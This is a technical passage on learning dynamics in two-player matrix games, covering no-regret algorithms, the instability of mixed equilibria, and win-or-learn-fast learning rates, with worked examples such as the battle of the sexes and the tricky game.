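*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) calculated that the bound of Fiegel and colleagues grows with the square of the number of actions. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, October 2026) extended the $t^{-1/4}$ rate to zero-sum games that move between several states, provided that players can expect to reach every state within a bounded time whatever they do.

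Players who also see each other's actions can reach a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, as Hait and colleagues showed in May 2026. Zhang improved the dependence on the number of actions $d$, reaching $\sqrt{d/t}$, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. But these players are hardly independent learners. In the method of Hait and colleagues, they estimate the whole payoff table and periodically solve a game based on it. In Zhang's method, each player can compute both players' strategies from their shared observations. Both methods rely on the fact that a player in a zero-sum game who knows its own payoff also knows the opponent's.

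| What a player sees after each round | Last-iterate gap after $t$ rounds |
|---|---|
| Its exact gradient | $1/t$, or geometric at a game-dependent speed |
| Its sampled reward and the opponent's action | $t^{-1/2}$ |
| The expected payoff of its own mixed strategy | $t^{-1/4}$ |
| Its sampled reward only | $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability |

### Why the rates do not carry over to general-sum games

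The proof by Fiegel and colleagues relies on a property called monotonicity. Let $F(w)$ be the vector of both players' gradients with reversed signs at the strategy profile $w$. The game is monotone if

$$\langle F(w) - F(w'),\, w - w' \rangle \ge 0$$

for all profiles $w$ and $w'$. In a two-by-two game the left-hand side equals $-(u + u')\,\Delta x\,\Delta y$, where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the differences between the two profiles. In a zero-sum game it is always zero because $u' = -u$. For the two drivers it is $-4\,\Delta x\,\Delta y$, which is negative whenever both move towards the same side of the road.

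In a monotone game, even a small penalty on extreme strategies makes the players converge. A penalty that pulls each player back with strength $\tau$ changes the eigenvalues of matching pennies from $\pm 4i$ to $-\tau \pm 4i$, so any positive $\tau$ is enough for convergence. The drivers' eigenvalues become $-\tau \pm 2$, and $-\tau + 2$ is positive whenever $\tau$ is less than 2. Fiegel and colleagues' players gradually remove the penalty, so the drivers would eventually leave their mixed equilibrium.

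The methods of Maiti et al. and Zhang fail for another reason. Their players use running averages of the strategies that an internal learning algorithm recommends. Those averages approach a Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game but need not in a general-sum game.

Some games outside the zero-sum case also have enough structure. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader converges geometrically in harmonic games with any number of players, under a mild regularity condition. In a harmonic game, the players' gains and losses from all solo deviations cancel at every combination of actions, once each deviation has a suitable positive weight. Matching pennies is harmonic with equal weights, because at any outcome one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2. The tram game is harmonic with unequal weights. The game with two drivers is not harmonic,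 because when both are on the left, either would lose by switching, and no positive weights can make two losses cancel.

Harmonic games always have a fully mixed equilibrium. They need not be zero-sum, even after rescaling, so this result covers games that the theorems for GA-SPP do not. But it requires every player to see the expected payoff of each of its actions, and the constants in the rate depend on the game.

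## Battle of the sexes and no-regret learning

Two friends want to spend the evening together. The row player prefers the concert, the column player prefers the match, and neither enjoys going alone.

| | Column: concert | Column: match |
|---|---|---|
| Row: concert | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row: match | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes. It has two strict equilibria, one at each event, and a mixed one. If $x$ and $y$ are the row and column players' probabilities of choosing the concert, the gradients are

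$$\frac{\partial V_r}{\partial x} = 3y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial V_c}{\partial y} = 3x - 2.$$

Both are zero at $x = 2/3$ and $y = 1/3$, so in the mixed equilibrium each player goes to their own favourite event two thirds of the time. They meet with probability only 4/9, and each earns 2/3. At a pure equilibrium, even the player who goes to their less preferred event earns more, with a payoff of 1.

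The game Jacobian has zeros on the diagonal and 3s off it, so its eigenvalues are 3 and −3. With $p$ and $q$ measured from the mixed equilibrium, $p + q$ grows like $e^{3t}$ and $p - q$ shrinks like $e^{-3t}$. Gradient learners therefore reach the mixed equilibrium only if they start exactly on the line $x + y = 1$. They end up at the concert if they start above the line and at the match if they start below it. As with the two drivers, forecasting does not help them reach the mixed equilibrium.

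The line passes through $x = y = 1/2$, a common starting point in simulations. Two identical learners who start there and see exact gradients will move to the mixed equilibrium, so the simulation appears to succeed. But if both starting probabilities are off by one millionth in the same direction, the error grows to 0.1 in about 390 steps of size 0.01.

### Follow the regularised leader and regret matching

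The same thing happens with more sophisticated learners. The explanation starts with the simplest way to learn from past payoffs, follow the leader, which picks whichever action would have earned the most so far. Hartline shows that an opponent who can predict this choice can make it earn 0 in every round, while one of the two fixed actions would have earned 1 at least half the time. An opponent can do this to any deterministic rule, so a no-regret learner has to randomise.

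Follow the regularised leader (FTRL) adds the randomness through a penalty. The player keeps a score $s_a$ for each action $a$, the total that the action would have earned so far, and plays

$$x = \arg\max_{x}\Big\{\eta \sum_a s_a x_a - h(x)\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is a convex penalty that is smallest when all actions are equally likely. Different penalties give different well-known algorithms.

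With $h(x) = \sum_a x_a \log x_a$, the solution is

$$x_a = \frac{e^{\eta s_a}}{\sum_b e^{\eta s_b}}.$$

This is multiplicative weights, also known as exponential weights or Hedge. Each round multiplies an action's weight by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is what the action would have earned in that round. In continuous time, with $\eta = 1$, each probability changes at the rate

$$\dot x_a = x_a\,(v_a - \bar v),$$

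where $v_a$ is the action's current expected payoff and $\bar v$ is the player's average payoff. Biologists know this equation as the replicator dynamics.

With $h(x) = \tfrac12\sum_a x_a^2$, the player uses the valid strategy closest to the vector of scores, which gives a version of projected gradient ascent. As long as every probability is positive, players in a two-action game move in the same direction as the gradient learners of the previous section. The two methods differ at the edge, where the scores keep accumulating while the probability stays at 0 or 1. A player who has spent a long time at the edge therefore takes longer to leave it.

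In the battle of the sexes, multiplicative weights gives

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(3y-1), \qquad \dot y = y(1-y)(3x-2).$$

The eigenvalues at the mixed equilibrium are now 2/3 and −2/3, so players move away from it more slowly. The line $x + y = 1$ still separates the starting points that lead to the concert from those that lead to the match.

Regret matching has no penalty. The player calculates each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the player did, ignores negative regrets, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the rest. Suppose that after ten rounds the column player has gone to each event five times, and the row player has earned 4. Always choosing the concert would have earned the row player 10, and always choosing the match 5. The regrets are 6 and 1, so the row player next chooses the concert with probability 6/7. Multiplicative weights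 with $\eta = 0.1$ would give the concert a probability of about 0.62.

Hart and Mas-Colell's 2000 procedure is a variant of regret matching. The player calculates how much more they would have gained by playing another action every time they played their most recent one, and switches to it with a probability proportional to that gain. This drives swap regret to zero, whereas plain regret matching is designed to remove ordinary regret.

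### What low regret guarantees in this game

Low regret restricts only the average joint play. Let $a$ be the share of rounds in which both players go to the concert and $d$ the share in which both go to the match. Let $b$ be the share in which each goes to their own favourite, and $c$ the share in which each goes to the other's favourite. If nobody has positive regret, then

$$b \le 2a, \qquad b \le 2d, \qquad 2c \le a, \qquad 2c \le d.$$

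For example, if the row player had always gone to the match, they would have gained $b$ and lost $2a$. These inequalities describe the coarse correlated equilibria of the game. If average regrets are at most $\varepsilon$ instead of zero, each inequality can fail by at most $\varepsilon$. By the bound in Hartline's review, multiplicative weights has an expected average regret of at most 0.033 after 10,000 rounds.

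Many kinds of behaviour meet these conditions. The friends can always go to the concert or always go to the match. They can also alternate between the two, which earns each of them 1.5 on average, whereas a fixed action would have earned at most 1. The mixed equilibrium also meets the conditions, with all four inequalities holding with equality.

Adding the inequalities shows that the players fail to coordinate in at most 5/9 of rounds, so their joint payoff is at least 4/3 per round. Only the mixed equilibrium gives a payoff that low, which makes it the worst long-run outcome for the pair that low regret allows. This is an early sign of the link between learnability and joint welfare.

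In battle of the sexes, a guarantee of low swap regret adds nothing to a guarantee of low regret, because each player has only two actions. Replacing "match" with "concert" every time it comes up is the same as always choosing the concert. Vanishing regret therefore implies vanishing swap regret, and the coarse correlated equilibria are exactly the correlated equilibria. The two guarantees can differ only when a player has more than two actions, as in Shapley's game, where no-regret learners can cycle.

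### Why mixed equilibria cannot attract these learners

The mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes is unstable because the learning dynamics have a positive eigenvalue there. Matching pennies has no such eigenvalue, but FTRL players do not approach its equilibrium either. Flokas and colleagues found an explanation that covers these and all other matrix games by studying the players' scores instead of their probabilities.

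In continuous time, an action's score grows at a rate equal to its current expected payoff. That payoff depends on the other players' strategies but not on the player's own, so a player's scores do not directly affect their own rates of change. The divergence of the motion is therefore zero. By Liouville's formula, any set of starting scores keeps the same volume as its points move, though its shape may change.

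Adding the same number to all of a player's scores does not change the player's strategy. Flokas and colleagues remove this redundancy by using score differences. In the battle of the sexes, let $z$ and $w$ be the row and column players' scores for the concert minus their scores for the match. Under multiplicative weights,

$$\dot z = \frac{3}{1+e^{-w}} - 1, \qquad \dot w = \frac{3}{1+e^{-z}} - 2.$$

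The rate of change of $z$ depends only on $w$, and that of $w$ only on $z$, so any set of starting points in the $(z, w)$ plane keeps the same area as it moves. Near the mixed equilibrium, a small square of starting points stretches by a factor of $e^{2t/3}$ along one diagonal and shrinks by the same factor along the other.

Suppose some fully mixed equilibrium were asymptotically stable, and take a small patch of starting points close to the equilibrium but not containing it. Stability would keep all the paths from this patch in a bounded region of score differences. By Poincaré's recurrence theorem, when a motion preserves volume and stays in a bounded region, almost every point keeps returning close to where it started. But asymptotic stability would also make these paths converge to the equilibrium, so they would eventually stop returning to the patch. This is a contradiction, so no fully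 mixed equilibrium can be asymptotically stable.

This argument does not apply to pure equilibria, because they lie infinitely far out in score space. As the friends settle on the concert, $z$ grows at a rate close to 2 and $w$ at a rate close to 1. A patch of starting points keeps its area as it moves towards infinity, while the probabilities of choosing the match shrink roughly like $e^{-2t}$ and $e^{-t}$.

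Equilibria in which players randomise over some actions and never use others need an extra step, which depends on the penalty:

- With the entropy penalty, an action that starts with probability zero keeps it forever. If the equilibrium were asymptotically stable in the full game, it would also be asymptotically stable in the smaller game without the unused actions. But it is fully mixed in that game, so the first argument rules this out.
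- With the quadratic penalty, probabilities can reach zero in finite time. Near the equilibrium, the unused actions fall behind by at least some amount $c$ per unit of time. If the slopes of the penalty can offset a lead of at most $G$, those actions have probability zero after a time of at most $2G/c$. From then on the players are effectively in the smaller game.

The proof assumes that every unused action earns strictly less than the actions in use, which is true at all equilibria of almost all games. Under this assumption, only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable. For entropy-like penalties, Flokas and colleagues also proved that any asymptotically stable set of strategy profiles, such as a cycle that nearby profiles converge to, must contain at least one pure profile.

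### Why strict equilibria do attract them

The converse is easier to see. Suppose both players use multiplicative weights and are close to agreeing on the concert. As a measure of how far they still have to go, take $L = -\log x - \log y$, which is zero only when both choose the concert with certainty. Its rate of change is

$$\dot L = -(1-x)(3y-1) - (1-y)(3x-2).$$

If $x$ is above 2/3 and $y$ is above 1/3, $L$ falls until it reaches zero. Both probabilities rise throughout, so the players never leave this region.

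Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, extended this reasoning to other penalties, separate rounds and noisy payoffs. They replaced $L$ with the Fenchel coupling,

$$F(x^*, s) = h(x^*) + \max_x\{\langle s, x\rangle - h(x)\} - \langle s, x^*\rangle,$$

which measures how far a player's scores $s$ are from producing the equilibrium strategy $x^*$. Near a strict equilibrium every player's payoffs point towards it, so the coupling tends to fall. If the steps shrink fast enough, the accumulated noise is too small to stop this with high probability. Certainty is impossible, since a run of misleading payoffs can always push the players out of the region.

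Giannou and colleagues found that the result holds even for players who see only their own rewards, with the same equilibria stable as for players who have more information. Such a player divides each reward by the probability of the action taken, as in the log-barrier method of the previous section, and explores at random with a probability that falls over time. Step sizes that fall slightly faster than $n^{-2/3}$ and exploration rates that fall slightly faster than $n^{-1/3}$ are enough.

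Their proof that mixed equilibria are unstable under noise shows only that the players can't stay within a neighbourhood of the equilibrium smaller than a single noisy step. At a mixed equilibrium, the observed payoffs of two actions in use will sometimes differ by chance, and the next update then changes the player's probabilities. The proof doesn't show how far the players will eventually move from the equilibrium.

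### What the theorem leaves open

Asymptotic stability is a demanding standard, and an equilibrium can fail it without driving players away. In matching pennies, two players who use multiplicative weights in continuous time keep the product

$$x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$$

constant. The product is largest at the equilibrium, so the players move around it on closed loops. The equilibrium is neutrally stable, and the players' average strategies converge to it. A forecaster who needs only the approximate probabilities, and knows that the players started near the equilibrium, could still use it.

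The theorem only establishes which points attract all nearby starts. It does not rule out the paths along $x + y = 1$ that reach the mixed equilibrium in the battle of the sexes, and it does not guarantee that players will find a pure equilibrium in games that have one.

Flokas and colleagues write that mixed equilibrium is "antithetical to no-regret learning", but their proof covers only the plain form of FTRL. It does not cover regret matching or the optimistic versions of FTRL, and the optimistic versions can converge to a fully mixed equilibrium in harmonic games.

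However, noise can break neutral stability. In *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) added continual random shocks to the scores of FTRL players with entropy-like penalties. They proved that in every game and at every noise level, each player comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite time, and returns close to one infinitely often even if they move away. Play can converge only to pure equilibria.

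In matching pennies, players therefore do not stay on the closed loops. The expected time to leave any region that keeps a distance from the edge of the square is finite, but the expected time to return is infinite. This happens because shocks accumulate in the scores much like steps in a random walk, and players turn any large score difference into a nearly pure strategy. In this model, a late shock moves the scores as much as an early one, so the result applies to learners who do not reduce their learning rate over time.

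### Learners who see only realised actions

Players who do reduce their learning rate face a different problem if they see only each other's actions and not the probabilities behind them. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, studied two-by-two games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed. Matching pennies and the tram game belong to this class, but the battle of the sexes does not. They proved that the players' strategies cannot converge to the equilibrium with probability one if both players' rules meet these conditions:

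- Total regret after $t$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt t$, which is the best possible rate.
- The player's strategy depends only on the round number and on how often the opponent has used each action.
- In any given round, the player's probability of an action either never falls or never rises as the opponent's frequency increases.

Multiplicative weights with a learning rate of $1/\sqrt t$ meets all three. Suppose the column player in matching pennies always chooses heads with probability exactly 1/2. After a million rounds, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 500. If it is one standard deviation above its mean, heads would have earned the row player 1,000 in total and tails −1,000. The learning rate is now 0.001, so the difference in weighted scores is 2, and the row player chooses heads with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. Deviations at least this large, in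 either direction, occur about a third of the time. Playing more rounds doesn't shrink these swings in the row player's strategy, because the typical deviation grows like $\sqrt t$ while the learning rate shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$.

The general proof first shows that every rule with such low regret must be this sensitive. If an opponent plays the equilibrium mix for most of $t$ rounds and then a single action for the last few multiples of $\sqrt t$ rounds, a player who hardly reacts misses a gain larger than their permitted regret. So at infinitely many times, a change of order $1/\sqrt t$ in the opponent's action frequencies must move the player's strategy by some fixed amount.

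By the central limit theorem, an opponent who always plays the equilibrium mix will produce changes of the same order by chance, so a player who looks only at frequencies cannot distinguish the two opponents.

When both players learn, the proof is by contradiction. If the column player's strategy converged to the equilibrium mix, the column player's actions would remain random enough for a version of the central limit theorem to apply. Low regret keeps the average of the column player's strategies within order $1/\sqrt t$ of equilibrium, so changes in those strategies cannot cancel the chance fluctuations in the actions. The row player would then keep moving away from equilibrium by a fixed amount with a probability that does not shrink to zero.

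Muthukumar and colleagues extended the result to optimistic rules that give extra weight to a fixed number of recent rounds, and to some rules that adapt their learning rates. They expect it to hold without the third condition too, but have not proved this. Optimism therefore makes strategies converge when players see exact probabilities, but not when these players see only actions, although their average strategies still converge.

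The other two conditions matter more. With a learning rate of $t^{-3/4}$, the same lucky streak of heads would move the row player only to 0.516. However, the regret guarantee weakens to order $t^{3/4}$, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also does not apply to the zero-sum methods of the previous section that converge with sampled rewards, because their players respond to more than the opponent's action frequencies.

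### Simulations of coordination and collapse

Some simulations in which learners end up playing pure strategies test something other than these theorems, though they may seem to confirm them. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) ran reinforcement learners in several two-by-two games. Some agents maximised expected reward, and others had human-like attitudes to gains and losses. In a game they call Crawford's counterexample, the agents always ended up with pure strategies, which Waldner and colleagues describe as a failure to find the mixed equilibrium at (1/2, 1/2).

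| | Column: first | Column: second |
|---|---|---|
| Row: first | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Row: second | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

With these payoffs, the game has no mixed equilibrium. The row player's first action is better whatever the column player does, and the column player's best reply to it is the second action, so this pair is the only equilibrium, and it is strict. Reward-maximising agents that learned to play it would have reached the correct solution, so the experiment cannot show that learning destroys mixed equilibria.

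The learners' design would limit the evidence even with a different table. Apart from occasional exploration, an agent picks the action with the higher estimated value, or randomises almost evenly if the estimates are within 0.1 of each other. It therefore cannot settle on a probability such as 3/5, which the row player needs in the mixed equilibrium of Waldner and colleagues' own battle of the sexes, where the payoffs are (3, 2) and (2, 3). Most pairings in that game also ended in pure play. Some agents that could remember the last two rounds chose each action half the time, but they may have been taking turns instead of randomising.

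*Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (Xu, Yachbes and Zhang, 2024) provides a more useful test, in which multiplicative weights and a no-swap-regret algorithm play a battle of the sexes with payoffs of (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). Each pairing played 100 runs of 1,000 rounds. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each player chooses their favourite action with probability 10/11 and earns about 0.09, and the two coordinate in only 17% of rounds.

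| Row player | Column player | Row's average payoff | Column's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Multiplicative weights | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Multiplicative weights | No-swap-regret | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| No-swap-regret | No-swap-regret | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Nearly equal average payoffs here reflect different runs settling on different pure equilibria, rather than mixing. The two players' payoffs total 1.1 at a pure equilibrium and 0.18 at the mixed one. Every pairing in the table averaged at least 1.06 over many runs, so the players must have coordinated in about 96% of rounds or more. All the players started by choosing both actions equally often, which is on the line that leads to the mixed equilibrium, but the randomness of their actions pushed them off it.

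In the mixed pairing, the multiplicative-weights player got its favourite outcome in about two thirds of rounds. Its opponent's no-swap-regret guarantee is stronger in general, but not really in a two-action game. Xu and colleagues traced the multiplicative-weights player's advantage to learning speed. Their no-swap-regret player runs one copy of multiplicative weights for each action and divides the losses among the copies, so with two actions it initially learns about half as fast. The faster player commits to its favourite action first, and the slower one adapts.

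To test this, they raised the no-swap-regret player's learning-rate parameter from 0.5 to 0.75, which doubles the effect of each loss on its weights, and ran 1,000 games per pairing. The advantage disappeared, and every player in every pairing averaged between 0.52 and 0.56.

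## The tricky game and learning rates that depend on winning or losing

The tricky game is a two-by-two game that looks harmless and has caught out at least one well-known learning method.

| | Column: first | Column: second |
|---|---|---|
| Row: first | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row: second | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

No pair of actions is an equilibrium. If both players use their first action, the row player would rather switch to its second. The column player then prefers its second action too. Once it switches, the row player prefers to return to its first action, and then so does the column player.

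If $x$ and $y$ are the row and column players' probabilities of the first action, the gradients are $1 - 2y$ and $2x - 1$. They are both zero only at $x = y = 1/2$, the only equilibrium. The game Jacobian has zeros on the diagonal and −2 and 2 off it, so its eigenvalues are $\pm 2i$. Plain gradient learners therefore circle the equilibrium as they do in matching pennies, but at half the speed.

The similarity goes further. With $p = x - 1/2$ and $q = y - 1/2$, the expected payoffs are

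$$V_r = \tfrac32 - 2pq - 2q, \qquad V_c = \tfrac32 + 2pq + 2p.$$

The terms in $pq$ are the payoffs of matching pennies at half the stakes, with one player's actions relabelled. The term $-2q$ depends only on the column player's strategy. Because of it, the row player gains 1 whenever the column player uses its second action and loses 1 whenever the column player uses its first. The column player's payoff has a similar term that depends only on the row player's strategy. These terms don't change either player's gradient with respect to its own strategy, but they do change its payoff, which matters if the player adjusts its learning rate according to how well it is doing.

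### Win or learn fast

In the battle of the sexes simulations of Xu and colleagues, the faster learner tended to get its favourite outcome. Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, instead used learning speed to stop players from circling. Under their "win or learn fast" (WoLF) rule, a player takes small steps when winning and large steps when losing. A player doing unusually well should expect the opponent to react soon, so it has little reason to commit further to its current strategy. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), on multi-agent reinforcement learning, adds that a slow learner gives faster learners a steadier opponent to learn against.

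Everything depends on what counts as winning. In WoLF-IGA, the version for infinitesimal gradient ascent, the row player is winning if its current strategy earns more against the opponent's current strategy than its own equilibrium strategy $x^*$ would:

$$V_r(x, y) > V_r(x^*, y).$$

Suppose $uu'$ is negative and the only equilibrium is fully mixed. With $p$ and $q$ measured from that equilibrium, the difference between the two sides is $upq$ for the row player and $u'pq$ for the column player. Since $u$ and $u'$ have opposite signs, exactly one player is winning at any moment, unless one of them is exactly at its equilibrium probability. The row player's gradient is $uq$, so $upq$ is positive, and the row player is winning, when it is moving away from $x^*$. Players who follow the rule therefore leave their equilibrium probabilities slowly and return to them quickly.

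This turns the closed orbit into an inward spiral. Let $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ be the two learning rates, and take a quarter of a lap in which the row player is returning and the column player is leaving:

$$\dot p = \ell_{\max}\,uq, \qquad \dot q = \ell_{\min}\,u'p.$$

Along this path $\ell_{\min}|u'|p^2 + \ell_{\max}|u|q^2$ stays constant, so the path is a piece of an ellipse. If the quarter starts at $|p| = P$ and $q = 0$, it ends at $p = 0$ and

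$$|q| = P\sqrt{\frac{|u'|}{|u|}}\sqrt{\frac{\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}}}.$$

In the next quarter the column player returns quickly and the row player leaves slowly. The factor with $u$ and $u'$ cancels, and the row player ends at a distance of $P\,\ell_{\min}/\ell_{\max}$ on the other side. After a full lap, the distance has shrunk by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}}\right)^2.$$

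If the large rate is twice the small one, each lap ends a quarter as far from the equilibrium as it began. Updating in discrete steps adds a little outward drift. In matching pennies with step sizes of 0.01 and 0.02, the drift is about 20% per lap, so a lap ends at about 30% of its starting distance instead of 25%.

The volume argument of Flokas and colleagues does not rule this out, because it applies only if a player's scores do not affect their own rates of change. But a WoLF player's speed depends on its own strategy. The player slows down abruptly when it passes its equilibrium probability, so nearby paths bunch up there.

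### What the theorem requires

*Convergence of Gradient Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2001) showed that in every two-by-two game, the strategies of two WoLF-IGA players converge to a Nash equilibrium in continuous time, for any two learning rates with $\ell_{\max} > \ell_{\min} > 0$. Bowling's doctoral thesis, *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations* (2003), gives the full proof. This convergence result is stronger than the one for plain gradient ascent, where sometimes only average payoffs converge.

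The theorem doesn't specify which equilibrium the players reach. Variable rates change the speed at which each player moves but not the direction, so in the battle of the sexes almost all starting points still lead to one of the pure equilibria.

One WoLF player is enough to stop the circling. If the opponent uses plain gradient ascent, each lap shrinks the distance by a factor of $\ell_{\min}/\ell_{\max}$ instead of its square. In *Convergent Gradient Ascent in General-Sum Games*, Banerjee and Peng proposed a refined version of WoLF-IGA that is guaranteed to converge both in self-play and against plain gradient ascent. They also analysed the variable rate with control theory and found that WoLF-IGA converges as fast as possible under some constraints.

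However, WoLF-IGA requires each player to know its own equilibrium strategy. In his thesis, Bowling plays this down, arguing that a player can compute an equilibrium from payoffs it already knows. But a gradient learner knows only its own payoff table, and its equilibrium strategy depends on the opponent's payoffs, so WoLF-IGA is not uncoupled. In the tram game, a passenger would have to know the inspector's bonus to tell whether he is winning.

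A player with that knowledge could also play the equilibrium from the start. Bowling argues for learning anyway because the opponent may not be playing its equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy earns zero on average against an opponent who almost always chooses rock, while a gradient learner moves towards always choosing paper.

### WoLF-PHC

Bowling and Veloso's practical version, WoLF-PHC, drops all of these knowledge requirements. It builds on policy hill-climbing (PHC), in which a player estimates what each action is worth and shifts probability towards the action that looks best. In a matrix game, a WoLF-PHC player starts with equal probabilities and estimates of zero, and repeats five steps:

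1. Draw an action from the current strategy $\pi$, with a little random exploration.
2. Observe the reward $r$ and update the estimate for the action $a$ just taken, $Q(a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(a) + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ is the value learning rate.
3. Update $\bar\pi$, the average of all the strategies used so far.
4. Compare $\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a)$ with $\sum_a \bar\pi(a)Q(a)$. If the current strategy looks better than the average one, the player is winning and uses the small policy learning rate $\delta_w$. Otherwise it uses the large rate $\delta_l$.
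5. Move up to that much probability to the action with the highest estimate, taking it from the other actions.

PHC leaves out steps 3 and 4 and uses a single learning rate. The average strategy replaces the unknown equilibrium strategy. This is reasonable for players who circle an equilibrium, because their average strategies often approach it. The player never sees the opponent's actions or payoffs, so the method is uncoupled.

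Unlike a gradient learner, a PHC player takes steps of the same size no matter how large the better action's advantage is. If the estimates were exact and the average strategy were 1/2, two WoLF-PHC players in matching pennies would move in straight lines instead of along ellipses. A player returning to 1/2 from a distance $P$ would need $P/\delta_l$ rounds, during which the opponent would move away by $P\,\delta_w/\delta_l$. Over the four quarters of a lap, the distance would be multiplied by $(\delta_w/\delta_l)^4$, which is 1/16 if $\delta_l$ is twice $\delta_w$.

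Real estimates are noisy and lag, so nobody has turned this calculation into a theorem. Bowling's thesis reports simulations of up to a million rounds. With $\delta_l = 2\delta_w$, WoLF-PHC players spiralled towards the equilibrium in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, while PHC players kept circling. WoLF-PHC also converged against a PHC opponent in rock-paper-scissors, though more slowly. Bowling reduced the learning rates over time and kept exploration fixed at 5%. The published paths are single runs that he describes as typical, and he says that none of these results proves convergence.

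In games with more than two actions, comparison with the average strategy shows less accurately whether a player is winning. *Adaptive Policy Gradient in Multiagent Learning* (Banerjee and Peng, 2003) introduced PDWoLF, which replaces this comparison with another test and converged faster in such games in the paper's experiments.

### Two ways to misjudge winning

A natural alternative test for whether a player is winning is to compare its current payoff with the *value* of the equilibrium, which is its payoff when both players use their equilibrium strategies. The choice of test makes no difference in zero-sum games with a mixed equilibrium, but Bowling uses the tricky game in his thesis to show that it can matter in general-sum games.

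Suppose $x = 0.1$ and $y = 0.9$. The row player earns 1.02, and its equilibrium strategy would earn 0.7 against the same opponent, so it is winning by the WoLF-IGA test. By the value test it is losing, because 1.02 is below the equilibrium value of 1.5. (The thesis prints 2, which does not affect the argument.) Under the value test it therefore takes large steps, and its gradient of −0.8 moves $x$ further from 1/2. Its payoff is low because the column player's strategy makes the gift negative, so the low payoff is not a measure of the row player's own strategy.

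In this game, the row player's payoff exceeds 1.5 exactly when $-2q(1+p)$ is positive, which depends only on the sign of $q$. The column player's payoff exceeds 1.5 exactly when $p$ is positive. The players therefore use the right speeds in one quarter of the lap, the wrong speeds in the opposite quarter, and the same speed as each other in the other two. The shrinkage in the first quarter cancels the growth in the opposite one, so the players follow a closed, lopsided loop forever and never converge.

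WoLF-PHC does not use the value test, but it also seems to fail in the tricky game. In *A Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Non-linear Dynamics*, Abdallah and Lesser (2014) ran it ten times in this game, with the policy learning rate fixed at 0.002 and the value learning rate and exploration rate both fixed at 0.1, and the players did not converge. With the same settings, the players did better in matching pennies, although the runs varied a good deal.

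Abdallah and Lesser do not derive the failure, and the average strategy cannot be the whole explanation. WoLF-PHC's comparison in step 4 comes down to the sign of

$$(x - \bar x)\,\big(Q(1) - Q(2)\big).$$

With exact estimates, the gift cancels out of the difference between the two actions' values. If the average strategy has also reached 1/2, the test gives the same result as WoLF-IGA's. Since WoLF-PHC uses only the signs of these differences, players with exact estimates would make the same moves in the tricky game as in matching pennies, apart from the relabelling. An average that has not yet settled would mislead them equally in both games.

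So the problem probably lies in the estimates. A player updates only the action it has used, so its two estimates describe the opponent at different times, and the gift no longer cancels. Suppose the row player uses its first action with probability 0.2, its average strategy uses that action with probability 1/2, and $y$ has just fallen from 0.55 to 0.4. The first action is now worth 1.8 and the second 1.6. The player uses the first action too little, so it is losing and should move quickly towards 1/2. But if its estimate for this rarely used action dates from when $y$ was 0.55, that estimate is 1.35. The player then values its current strategy at 1.55 and its average strategy at about 1.48, so it concludes that it is winning and takes a small step in the wrong direction.

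In matching pennies, the same delay does less harm. If the column player's probability of heads has risen from 0.45 to 0.6, heads is worth 0.2 to the row player and tails is worth −0.2. The row player's outdated estimate for heads is −0.1, which is still higher than −0.2, so the row player ranks the two actions correctly.

Such delays are plausible at Abdallah and Lesser's settings. With a value learning rate of 0.1, the rewards in an action's value estimate date, on average, from about ten plays of that action ago. If the action is played with probability 0.1, that is about 100 rounds, during which an opponent moving by 0.002 per round can shift its strategy by 0.2.

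The gift also adds noise. At the equilibrium, the row player's first action yields 0 or 3 at random, and its second yields 1 or 2. With a value learning rate of 0.1, the estimated difference between the actions' values has a standard deviation of about 0.36. The true difference reaches that size when the opponent's probability of playing either action differs from 1/2 by 0.18. In matching pennies, the true difference equals the standard deviation of its estimate when that probability differs from 1/2 by 0.08.

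The evidence for the failure is not entirely consistent, though. In the conference version of *Convergence and No-Regret in Multiagent Learning*, Bowling describes a later method that converged in almost all the games he tried, including those with two players and two actions, and calls the results "nearly identical" to WoLF-PHC's in the same games. The conflicting results could come from tuning. Bowling used decreasing learning rates in his WoLF-PHC experiments, and he warns in his thesis against changing the strategy faster than the value estimates can follow. Abdallah and Lesser kept all their rates fixed because they wanted learners that could keep adapting. Either way, WoLF-PHC has no convergence guarantee in the tricky game, and the theorem for WoLF-IGA does not provide one.

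### GIGA-WoLF

That later method is GIGA-WoLF, which Bowling (2005) designed in *Convergence and No-Regret in Multiagent Learning* to combine the convergence of WoLF with a guarantee of no regret. It builds on GIGA, Martin Zinkevich's extension of gradient ascent to any number of actions. In GIGA, the player adds a multiple of the payoff vector to its strategy and then takes the nearest valid strategy.

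A GIGA-WoLF player keeps two strategies. It acts according to $x_t$, and uses $z_t$, which moves more slowly, only for comparison. Let $r_t$ be the vector of payoffs that its actions would have earned in round $t$, and let $P$ stand for taking the nearest valid strategy. The player computes

$$\hat x_{t+1} = P(x_t + \eta_t r_t),$$

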